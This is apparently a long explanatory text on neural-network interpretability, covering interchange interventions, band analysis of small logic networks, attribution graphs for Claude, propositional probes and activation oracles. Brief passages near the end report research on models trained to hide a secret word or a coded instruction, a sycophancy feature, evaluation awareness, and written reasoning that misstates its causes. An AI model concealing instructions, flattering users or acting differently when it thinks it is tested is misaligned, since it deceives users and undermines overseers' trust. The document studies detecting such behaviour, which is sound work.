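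Their experiments support this. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps fitted both equalities almost perfectly in all three layers, whereas DAS had worked well only in the first. On an untrained network, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%. On the task of choosing the right name, maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models and also fitted trained models too small to do it. Geiger and colleagues had also tried ordinary DAS on untrained networks, but could raise the IIA only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

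The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general step, so testing on new kinds of input can reveal this problem. Linear maps also tracked the model's ability more closely, approaching a perfect fit only once the model's training was complete. Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the search to linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, the interpreter has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

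### What a passed test shows

A passed test does show that the interpreter can change a hidden state and correctly predict the effect on the answer, which generating inputs can't show. *PLOT* (2026) describes a high IIA as support for the proposed match on the tested pairs, but not as proof of an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that IIA compares only final outputs, not the algorithm's other variables. So when an argument has several steps, we should also check the intermediate ones. If the claim is "v₁₁ is large, so v₂₁ is on, so the answer is class 1", then copying v₁₁ = 2 into the run on (1, 1) should turn on v₂₁, and it does.

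Makelov and colleagues advise running DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which all the information at a position has to pass through, and confirming the result by other means. They checked their own directions on sentences with new names, objects and places. Two further checks, deleting the direction and repeating the search on an untrained network, take little effort compared with interpreting the step.

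Failed swaps also help show where an interpretation holds. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, and look for what distinguishes the inputs where the interpretation works from those where it doesn't. In a small logic task, repeating this procedure recovered a complete algorithm without an initial hypothesis.

We can apply the idea to "x₁ is greater than x₂", which had an IIA of 94%. When the base has x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, v₁₂ is zero and every swap succeeds. All the failures occur in the other half of the square, where the label fails on 12% of swaps, or 24% if we count only sources with v₁₁ on. There, v₁₁ has to exceed 0.4v₁₂, and v₁₂ is never more than 2, so a value of v₁₁ above 0.8 is always enough. This gives two premises that never fail a swap:

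- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ is greater than x₂, the answer is class 1.
- If x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.8, the answer is class 1.

Together they cover 79% of the inputs that lead to class 1. The other 21% have a positive x₁ + x₂ and a smaller difference between x₁ and x₂, and the argument for these inputs has to include both neurons.

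## Two small networks whose steps were read as deductions

When a task is small enough, an interpreter can run the network on every input, group the inputs by the hidden patterns they produce, and check each label against all the inputs. Two studies came close to this, then combined the labels into arguments that conclude with the network's answer. One network judged logic problems, and the other identified whether the eye, the hand or both had moved.

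### Activation bands in a logic network

Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a network that he, Michael Dawson and three colleagues analysed in 1995. It was trained on 576 short arguments by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, such as "If A then B. A. Therefore B" and "Not both C and D. C. Therefore not D". The first premise has one of three connectives ("or", "if…then" or "not both…and"), and the statements are letters from A to D, with or without a "not". The network has 14 inputs that encode the argument, ten hidden neurons, and three outputs that give the argument's type and whether it is valid.

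The hidden neurons are *value units*. A value unit's activation follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, so it is high when the neuron's total z is near a preferred value m and falls towards zero on both sides:

a = e^(−π(z − m)²).

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a value unit can test for a range by itself. For the clinic's two tests, a value unit with the total A + B and a preferred value of 1 detects disagreement without hidden neurons, because its activation is 1 when exactly one test is positive and 0.04 otherwise.

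To interpret the network, Berkeley and his colleagues froze the weights after training, ran all 576 problems again, and plotted each hidden neuron's activations as dots along a line. The dots often formed separate clusters, which they called *bands*. For each band, they looked for *definite features*, input properties shared by every problem in the band. A definite feature can be a single input that always has the same value, or a pair of inputs that are always equal or always opposite. In the clinic example, the two tests vary within the upper band but are always opposite, while in the lower band they are always equal.

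Hidden neuron 8 has three bands:

| Mean activation | Problems | Shared property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 192 | The connective is "or" |
| 0.11 | 192 | The connective is "if…then" |
| 0.82 | 192 | The connective is "not both…and" |

Each band contains only one connective, and together they contain all 576 problems, so every label has a precision and recall of 1. An interpreter who looked only at the strongest inputs would have found just one of the three connectives, "not both…and", and might have treated both 0.03 and 0.11 as off. Whether such a small difference affects the outputs depends on their weights.

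Neuron 3 is more typical. One of its bands contains 456 problems with a median activation of 0.00 and no definite features. Another contains 12 problems, all of the form "Not A or B. B. Therefore A", where the second statement in the first premise may also have a "not". All 12 arguments are invalid, because their premises are true and their conclusion false when A is false and B is true. In the last band, with 86 problems, the conclusion always has the same letter as the first statement in the first premise, and the second premise has the same letter as the second statement. (The counts add up to 554, which leaves 22 problems unaccounted for.)

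The 12 invalid arguments are outside the 86-problem band but have both of its properties. A band's definite features are true of every problem in it, so their recall is always 1, but problems outside the band may have them too. A band can have a clear meaning without any definite features. For example, no input is constant across the three kinds of patient with at least one positive test, and their two tests are neither always equal nor always opposite. The method therefore misses "at least one test is positive", along with many other statements that contain an "or".

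Berkeley and his colleagues concluded that bands without definite features, which were common near zero activation, contain the problems to which the neuron isn't sensitive. But a problem in neuron 3's large band is at least not one of the 12 invalid arguments, and a deduction can use that as a premise.

### The network's rule for modus ponens

*Modus ponens* is the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". All valid modus ponens problems produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden neurons, with neuron 8 in its "if…then" band and neuron 3 in its band without definite features. Berkeley and his colleagues combined the bands' definite features into a rule that the network appeared to follow. Berkeley compares this rule with the textbook rule.

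| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if…then" | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise has the same letter as the "if" part | Yes | Yes |
| Both of these have a "not", or neither does | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion has the same letter as the "then" part | Yes | Yes |
| Both of these have a "not", or neither does | Yes | No |

The network's rule can be read as a deduction from four properties of a problem to the verdict "valid modus ponens". The rule would also accept the invalid argument "If A then B. A. Therefore not B", because it lacks a condition that would exclude it. Berkeley attributes this gap to the restricted training set, in which the network could classify every problem without checking that condition.

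The two rules agree on the 576 problems but differ outside them. We can call the network's rule "modus ponens" only for problems like those in training. If this reading is right, the network will classify the invalid argument as valid, which would be easy to check.

### Bands that stand for groups

In his paper, first presented in 1997, Berkeley suggested that networks like this one may really be symbolic systems, since their bands stand for things such as connectives. His former co-author Dawson disagreed, arguing with Piercey in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999) that bands with such simple meanings are rare and that networks don't combine them the way a symbolic program combines symbols.

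Their example is a network with six hidden value units that answers questions such as "Who is Victoria's father?" They trained it on 52 questions about each of six families, or 312 in total. Two hidden neurons have bands that identify the family, and the other four mostly have bands that correspond to mixed groups of people. The question about Victoria's father falls into these four bands:

- The question doesn't ask for an aunt or uncle (156 questions).
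- It asks for a parent of the second woman in the middle generation (12 questions).
- It asks for a parent of either person with that number in the middle generation, or for the spouse of the person with that number in the oldest generation (36 questions).
- It asks for a male relative (156 questions).

No single statement identifies the father, but together they do. The 12-question band and the "male relative" band are enough by themselves. If we ask for Victoria's mother instead, only the last band changes.

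A reader can accept this result and follow the network's reasoning without deciding whether the network is "symbolic". Many of these bands join unrelated relationships with "or", so they would look polysemantic, but they work well as premises because they overlap on only one person. Piercey and Dawson also point out that a correctly labeled neuron may not be sufficient by itself. They say the network would not give the right family if it had only one of its two family neurons, the one with a band that contains only questions about family 5.

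### Eye, hand or both

Berkeley's method was designed for value units, but hidden neurons with a more common activation function can also settle at a few distinct levels. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Their network is based on a model of neurons in the monkey brain. It has 55 inputs that respond to a movement, each with a preferred direction that depends on whether the eye alone, the hand alone or both moved. Four outputs give the movement's direction and which of the three cases it was.

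In a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, 35 neurons had a nearly constant activation with the same sign in two of the cases, and an activation that changed sign with direction in the third. Suppose a neuron is positive for every hand movement and every movement of both. A negative activation then means that the eye moved alone, but a positive one leaves all three cases possible, because the neuron is also positive for eye movements in some directions. Together, these neurons still identify the case, because for every direction at least one of them has a sign that occurs in only one case.

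Belfiore and colleagues then added a second hidden layer with 25 neurons. They could express the activations of 23 as propositions, but the other two were hard to interpret. Eight of the 23 were always positive in one case and always negative in another, regardless of direction. If a neuron is always positive for the eye and always negative for the hand, a positive activation rules out the hand and a negative one rules out the eye. Its sign can vary in the remaining case, "both", so it never rules that case out.

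Three neurons of this kind, one for each pair of cases, are enough to determine the answer:

| What made the movement | Neuron I | Neuron II | Neuron III | What the fixed signs rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Varies | + | + | Hand (II), both (III) |
| Hand | + | − | Varies | Both (I), eye (II) |
| Both | − | Varies | − | Hand (I), eye (III) |

For an eye movement, the argument is "it was not the hand, it was not both, so it was the eye". This also assumes that exactly one of the three cases holds. Belfiore and colleagues argue that the network learned this in training, because the loss penalises any mixture of the cases. The layer had two neurons of type I and three each of types II and III, so the same argument could be made with any of 18 sets of three neurons, one of each type.

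An output layer can carry out this deduction with a simple sum. Write I, II and III for the three activations, and compute one score per case:

eye = II + III

hand = I − II

both = −I − III

For an eye movement, II and III are 1, so the eye's score is 2. The other scores are I − 1 and −I − 1, which can't exceed 0 whatever the value of I. The same holds for the other two cases. Two combinations of signs, such as I and II positive with III negative, rule out all three cases and make every score 0. These weights are only an illustration, since the real network represents the three cases as the corners of a triangle, but they show how adding activations can amount to reasoning by elimination.

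### More layers or more neurons

With a third hidden layer, some neurons became more informative. Eleven neurons in the last layer were of the types in the table. Another seven had a fixed sign in each of the three cases, such as positive for the eye and negative for the other two, so one could always tell from the sign whether that case held. None relied on direction any longer.

Belfiore and colleagues propose a score, the logical value, that gives a neuron 1/4 for every case that one of its signs rules out, up to 3/4. They report only that this value rises with depth, but we can calculate the averages from their counts. The last hidden layer averages about 0.38 per neuron in the network with one hidden layer, 0.40 with two, and at least 0.43 with three.

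This rise looks small because the score does not measure how often a neuron is informative. If the three cases are equally common, a neuron like those in the table rules out one case on every input. A neuron with a fixed sign in all three cases rules out 4/3 cases on average. But a neuron that identifies the eye in only half of all directions rules out 1/3 of a case on average, although it has the same score as a neuron in the table.

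Widening the second hidden layer from 25 to 50 neurons had the opposite effect. Only five of the 50 neurons had fixed signs that differed between cases, and there was no complete set of three. The wider network had a similar number of weights to the one with three hidden layers (5,450 and 4,725), and both learned the task. A different output code, which put the three cases at −1, 0 and 1 on one output neuron, also left too few propositions to deduce the answer, even though the network classified the movements well. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the steps will be readable. Belfiore and colleagues give counts for only one network of each design, so we don't know how much the counts would vary between training runs.

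### Propositions about the answer

In further experiments, networks had to decide whether a red bar and a green bar were separate, partly overlapped, or had one inside the other. When there were three hidden layers, every neuron in the last one indicated whether the bars were separate or whether one was inside the other. None indicated partial overlap, which had to be inferred by elimination from "not separate" and "not inside".

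When the bars' lengths and colours varied more, the network had four possible answers, and two neurons together determined all of them:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| + (partial overlap, or green inside red) | + (separate, or green inside red) | Green inside red |
| + | − (partial overlap, or red inside green) | Partial overlap |
| − (separate, or red inside green) | + | Separate |
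| − | − | Red inside green |

These arguments are valid, but their premises are only combinations of the possible answers. Belfiore and colleagues found no neuron for "the red bar is longer", although one would have helped to determine which bar could be inside the other. The network has already done most of the computation by the time these propositions appear, and the arguments leave out how it detected from the input that the bars were not separate.

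The labels also depended on the training data. In the simplest version, the red bar was always longer. When the researchers swapped the bars' colours, neurons that had responded to red without green responded to green without red. "The long bar without the short one" was therefore a better label, but nobody could have known this from the original images. The network's error rate rose from about 1% to 12% when the researchers swapped only the colours, and to 8% when they also changed the lengths.

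Belfiore and colleagues warn that their readings depend on the data, the network and its training loss, and the propositions they chose to test. They could in principle have tested every proposition, but there were too many. Their finding that the last layers contain only combinations of answers is therefore partly a result of which propositions they tested.

They did check whether the weights fitted the deductions. In a task with six possible answers, they took sets of three hidden neurons and multiplied each set's output weights by a table of what the neurons ruled out. If the weights carry out the deduction, each case should mainly support its own output. Sets that could prove more tended to fit this pattern better and have larger weights. This is only correlational evidence that the outputs use these neurons. Neither this study nor Berkeley's swapped hidden values to see whether the answer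 changed as predicted.

### Inferences that allow exceptions

"Rules out" is also too strong for many of these neurons. In the experiments with bars, a neuron counted as logical for a case if more than 80% of its activations in that case fell in the same third of its range. Suppose three cases are equally common, and a neuron is positive for 80% of inputs in one case and for half of the inputs in the other two. When the neuron is negative, the probability of the first case falls from 33% to 17%, so that case is still possible. If the neuron is positive for 95% of inputs in the first case, which is closer to the figure for most neurons, the probability falls to 5%.

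Logicians call an inference *defeasible* if new information can overturn its conclusion. If we know only that something is a bird, we infer that it can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin. Leitgeb, who later developed the "reasons" method with Hornischer, shows in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* that simple networks can carry out such inferences. Each node in his *inhibition nets* is on or off. An excitatory connection lets one node switch on another, and an inhibitory connection lets a node block an excitatory connection.

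His example has four nodes. Node 1 switches on nodes 2 and 3, while node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Each statement corresponds to a set of nodes:

- "It is a bird": node 1
- "It can fly": nodes 1 and 2
- "It has wings": nodes 1 and 3
- "It is a penguin": nodes 1 and 4

The premises determine which nodes are switched on from outside, and the network then runs until nothing changes. If only node 1 (bird) is switched on, the network ends with nodes 1, 2 and 3 on, which is read as the conclusion that the bird flies and has wings. If nodes 1 and 4 (penguin) are switched on, it ends with nodes 1, 3 and 4 on. The penguin still has wings, but it no longer follows that it flies.

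Leitgeb proves that classes of such networks correspond to several known systems of defeasible logic. The inferences of every network in a class satisfy the rules of its system, and for every set of inferences that satisfies those rules, some network in the class makes exactly those inferences. One of the rules is that learning something we already expected doesn't overturn our other conclusions. For example, if birds normally fly and normally have wings, then flying birds normally have wings.

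The proof assumes nodes that are fully on or off and connections without weights. Leitgeb reports that ordinary networks with on/off neurons and fixed weights can behave the same way, but the proof doesn't cover neurons with graded activations. The proof also assumes a meaning for each pattern. We could rename the four statements "is an adult", "has a job", "can vote" and "is a student", and the same rules would still describe the network. The theorem therefore shows that changes in activation can be valid defeasible inferences under a suitable interpretation, but it doesn't show which interpretation is right for a trained network.

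### What carries over to large networks

Both studies relied on conditions that large networks rarely meet. The logic network's inputs had direct meanings, so an input that was constant across a band could be read as a statement such as "the connective is 'or'", whereas a constant pixel in a band of photographs would mean very little. The researchers could also inspect all or nearly all of the relevant inputs. With a language model, they could inspect only a sample of texts, so they would know a band's shared features only for that sample.

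Distinct bands are also less likely in large networks. The GoogLeNet units studied by Zimmermann and colleagues had smooth distributions, which suggests this, and Belfiore and colleagues found less distinct levels even in their own more complex tasks, where neurons behaved more like estimates of probability. In the movement task, more layers helped but wider layers hurt, and large networks have many more layers than theirs and much wider ones. Belfiore and colleagues write that logical neurons survived when they enlarged their networks, but they cite an internal Huawei report for this.

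Finding the combinations would also be harder, because ten neurons with three bands each allow 59,049 of them. Gunay (2000), in *k-Means Clustering Analysis*, notes that nobody can sort the activation ranges by hand when there are many hidden neurons, and instead uses an algorithm to group inputs that produce similar activations across the whole layer. This makes the search practical, but the groups no longer provide a separate premise for each neuron.

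Reasoning by elimination doesn't depend on the network being small or the bands being sharp. A polysemantic neuron may still reliably rule something out, and a few such neurons may together leave only one possibility. In a large network, it is therefore worth checking which inputs never activate such a neuron, as well as which inputs do.

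## Reading the hidden steps of language models

Berkeley and his colleagues ran their network on all 576 logic problems and sorted the results into bands. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, but an interpreter can try to reconstruct the steps behind its answer to a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

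The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from sentences in its training data. As with the clinic's two networks, the answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### From Dallas to Austin

A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to follow both on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude:

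1. Train a *replacement model*, which uses features in place of the MLP neurons. The features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute while keeping few features active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, there were 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt. Copy the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, from the original model and hold them fixed. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, add the difference as an *error node*.
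3. Draw an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are features and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. Delete the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.
4. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with related labels and similar roles.

With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its activation times the weight between them. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.3, the edge between them is 0.6.

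The graph for the Dallas prompt has four main connections:

- Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate features that lead the model to name a capital.
- The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin".
- A shortcut runs directly from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", without passing through Texas.

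This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself, using labels and groups they had fixed beforehand. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the capital-naming features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

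They also swapped the intermediate step. When they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, they found a similar graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is good evidence that later layers use the Texas features to choose a capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Suppose the score for "Austin" is the Texas activation plus half the Dallas activation, and the score for "Sacramento" is the California activation. With Texas and Dallas at 1 and California at 0, "Austin" scores 1.5 and "Sacramento" scores 0. After a swap that sets Texas to 0 and California to 1, "Sacramento" leads by 1 to 0.5, even though a third of Austin's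 original score came through the shortcut. If the shortcut had a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the same swap would leave "Austin" ahead by 2 to 1, but setting California to 3 would still produce "Sacramento".

The strength of an intervention matters. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, which is a larger change than switching them off. They also had to inject replacements that were not U.S. states more strongly than those that were, and they suggest that the non-state replacements fit less naturally into the computation.

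Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic, because the method holds features in earlier layers at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

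Part of the gap comes from the error nodes, which keep the arithmetic correct but which nobody can label. If error nodes supplied a quarter of the input to the features for "Austin", a quarter of the support for that conclusion would be unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can also show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

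The short labels also leave out detail. One of the Texas features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role here. Another feature becomes active when "Austin" is likely to come next, yet it makes that word less likely. The researchers suspect such features may regulate the model's confidence.

People do most of the labelling and grouping by hand. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often see the key mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites a similar figure, about two hours per prompt. Its author, who had spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand, proposes measuring how features respond to short prompts about chosen concepts, then grouping the features by their responses.

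This work supports a claim about how the model handles a single prompt. The Oakland prompt extends that claim slightly, but showing how the model answers two-step questions in general would require many more prompts. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies found explicit two-step recall in some cases but not in others.

### What "Texas" says about Dallas

Even if the Texas label is right, an active Texas feature doesn't show what the model represents about Texas. For example, a model might be given the prompt "Anna lives in Dallas and Ben lives in Oakland. The capital of Ben's state is". Features for Anna, Ben, Texas and California might all be active, but a list of them would leave out who lives where. The list might be the same if Anna and Ben swapped cities, although the answer would then be "Austin" instead of "Sacramento".

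The list also doesn't show whether the model is asserting, denying or supposing that Dallas is in Texas, much as in Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans*. He suggests that a "sycophancy" feature, which is active when a model flatters the user, may reflect how the model is behaving without the model representing anything about sycophancy.

In the Dallas prompt, the context settles some of this, because only one city is mentioned and the swap shows that later layers use the active state to select which capital to name. The tests therefore support the proposition "the state whose capital is wanted is Texas". They give less support to "Dallas is in Texas", because the swap may not have changed where the model places Dallas. An interpreter could check by repeating the swap and asking the model whether a drive from Dallas to Houston crosses a state line.

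The argument also depends on the premise that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph has no node for this premise, but it has an edge from the Texas features to "Austin", and the edge's strength depends on the model's weights. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment and would be in a network's activations, from *dispositional* ones, which are stored in its weights. A complete search of the activations could therefore find every fact the model has inferred about this prompt and still miss a general fact that connects them.

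### Binding words into propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied how Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer version of Llama 2, represents facts about people described in a text. Each text names two people and gives each one's country, occupation and favourite food, so it contains six propositions, such as "Carol lives in Italy".

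Their method reads the six propositions from the activations:

1. For each word that might appear, such as "Italy", average the activations that represent it. Subtract the average for all countries, which leaves a direction for Italy.
2. In a new text, compare every token's activation at layer 20 with these directions. Assign the best match, or nothing if no match exceeds a threshold.
3. For each country, occupation and food found, pick the name with the highest *binding similarity* and output the pair as a proposition.

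The third step relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that an activation can contain one part that represents the word and another, the binding part, that represents what the word belongs with. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the activations for "Alice" and "Laos" have matching binding parts, and so do those for "Bob" and "Peru".

To find the directions that carry this information, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two people's binding parts. The model could then only guess who lived where, so it gave the right country a probability of 0.5. They then looked for pairs of small changes, x to the name and y to the country, that restored the connection. If x and y were single numbers, the probability might be 0.5 + 0.1xy. It stays at 0.5 if either x or y is zero, but rises to 0.6 when x = 1 and y = 1, and falls to 0.4 when x = 1 and y =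 −1. The coefficient 0.1 is the second derivative of the probability with respect to x and y, and it measures how closely the two directions are linked. They computed these derivatives for all 5,120 dimensions and kept the strongest 50.

Swapping the activations in those 50 dimensions between two names also swapped the countries the model gave for them. This worked when the text included three people, although the researchers had used only two to find the dimensions. Distributed alignment search found directions that worked for swaps between the first and second people but failed for swaps between the second and third.

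The table compares the probes with asking the model about each person. The overlap is again intersection over union, here between the output and the correct list of propositions.

| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
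| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

The probes were trained only on the simple templates, so the stories test whether they generalize. Their errors on the stories were mostly small. If five of six propositions are right and the sixth has the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. In the 45% of short stories where the probes made a mistake, the average overlap works out to about 0.78.

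The binding step is necessary. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the probes got no text completely right, and the overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. We would expect this overlap if the probes found every word but attached half of the countries, jobs and foods to the wrong person, because three correct and three incorrect propositions give 3/9.

Feng and colleagues take the last three rows as evidence that the model represents the text correctly even when it answers wrongly. But the facts in the text were the same in both cases, and a probe that detects those facts should be unaffected by what the model does next. So the results don't show that the model "believes" the propositions in any stronger sense than having registered them.

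The method also can't express negation. It pairs every country it finds with a name, so if it detects both words in "Greg does not live in Italy", it will output "Greg lives in Italy". It would give the same output for "Greg was born in Italy", because it infers the relation from Italy being a country. Although the swaps worked with three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues say the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

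They name changes over time as a natural next step, but the result may not always be found in a single place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it read about objects moving in and out of boxes. The probes could not consistently recover the overall state of the boxes from the last token's activations. As with coverage, a probe that always answers "not in this box" can score well in such tests, because most objects are in other boxes.

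### A log of everything the system thinks

Chalmers illustrates his proposed thought log with a game of chess. One entry is the goal of winning the game, and another is the judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win it. For the Dallas prompt, a log might contain:

- Goal: complete the sentence correctly.
- Judgement: the state containing Dallas is Texas.
- Judgement: the capital of that state is Austin.

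He also suggests *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that support it. An attribution graph has links of this kind, but between features instead of propositions. Feng and colleagues' probes produce propositions without links, and the only attitude they cover is something like belief.

A complete log of attitudes might be infinite, because someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas arguably also believes that either Dallas is in Texas or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar statements. Chalmers would limit the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or let people search it for the ones they need.

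No existing method comes close to this goal. Probes need a list of propositions in advance and examples labeled with whether each one is true. Feng and colleagues relax the first requirement by building propositions from words, which Chalmers calls suggestive but "far from open-ended". Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Chalmers suggests combining them with a method for binding concepts together. Models that write out their reasoning already produce sentences, but these sentences can misstate or omit what led to the answer. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

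### Asking another model

A model can also be trained to answer questions about activations directly, so nobody has to collect the inputs that produce them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles* with Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a model with some extra training. It receives activations from the original model along with a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answers in words.

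The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. If **h** is the oracle's activation and **v** is the one under study, the result is

**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖.

Dividing by the length ‖**v**‖ lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, but it also removes each activation's overall strength. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8) before the formula rescales them, so the oracle can't distinguish between them.

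The oracles trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after those that produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on information that was absent from the text. One test used 20 versions of Gemma that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, versions of Llama followed a coded instruction that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

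Despite these improvements, the oracle still got the secret word wrong in 79% of cases. The researchers could count the mistakes only because they knew the secret words, since a wrong word looks just as plausible as the right one. When nobody knows the right answer, an interpreter needs another way to catch errors.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from the text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. For the Dallas prompt, an oracle might recover the word "Dallas" and use what it learned in its own training to answer "Texas", whether or not the original model took that step. Lindsey and colleagues' method of replacing the Texas features with California ones offers a possible check. After the swap, an oracle that detects the intermediate step should answer "California",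 while one that relies on the word "Dallas" should still answer "Texas". *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several changes to the training, including better conversations and activations from several layers at once, but describes these as only a partial solution.

An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compared oracles based on Qwen3-8B that were trained identically, except that some learned from activations of the ordinary Qwen3-8B and others from activations of versions with a secret word. The paper reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An interpreter should therefore check that the oracle recognises a concept in activations known to contain it before treating "no" as evidence that the concept is absent.

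The wording of the question matters as well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model treated its situation as a test or as real use. The researchers asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then repeated the question with the options reversed, because language models tend to favour the option they saw last. Suppose "evaluation" leads by 1.5 points when it comes last and trails by 0.5 when it comes first. The average lead is 0.5 points, and the order shifts the result by 1 point in either direction, which is enough to change the answer if only one version is asked.

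Reversing the options does not show that the oracle uses "believe" in the intended sense. An activation might contain the idea of a test because the model has classified its situation as a test, or because the text mentions tests. To tell these cases apart, the interpreter could ask the same question about texts that discuss testing but clearly come from real use.

### Words that a model is ready to use

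*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, a method from Anthropic's researchers that puts activations into words without a second model. The paper's main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens describes a pattern by the words that it makes the model more likely to produce. Unlike Gur-Arieh and colleagues' quicker method, the lens also takes account of the layers between the pattern and the output:

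1. Measure how a small change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones.
2. Average the results over many tokens in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. For a new activation **h**, compute J**h**, apply the model's final weights, and list the words with the highest scores.

Averaging over many texts separates what a direction means from how one prompt uses it. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 texts, but raises the score of "8" by 0.5 in only one of them, which asks about legs. The average increase is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.0005 for "8", so the lens gives the word "spider".

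For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers replaced the activation along the "spider" direction with activation along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, and the swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate step for 54% of the questions on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

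The "ant" direction might already have contained a bit of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer rather than a premise. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step worked in earlier layers, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model represented the animal before the number of legs. In a longer example, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order.

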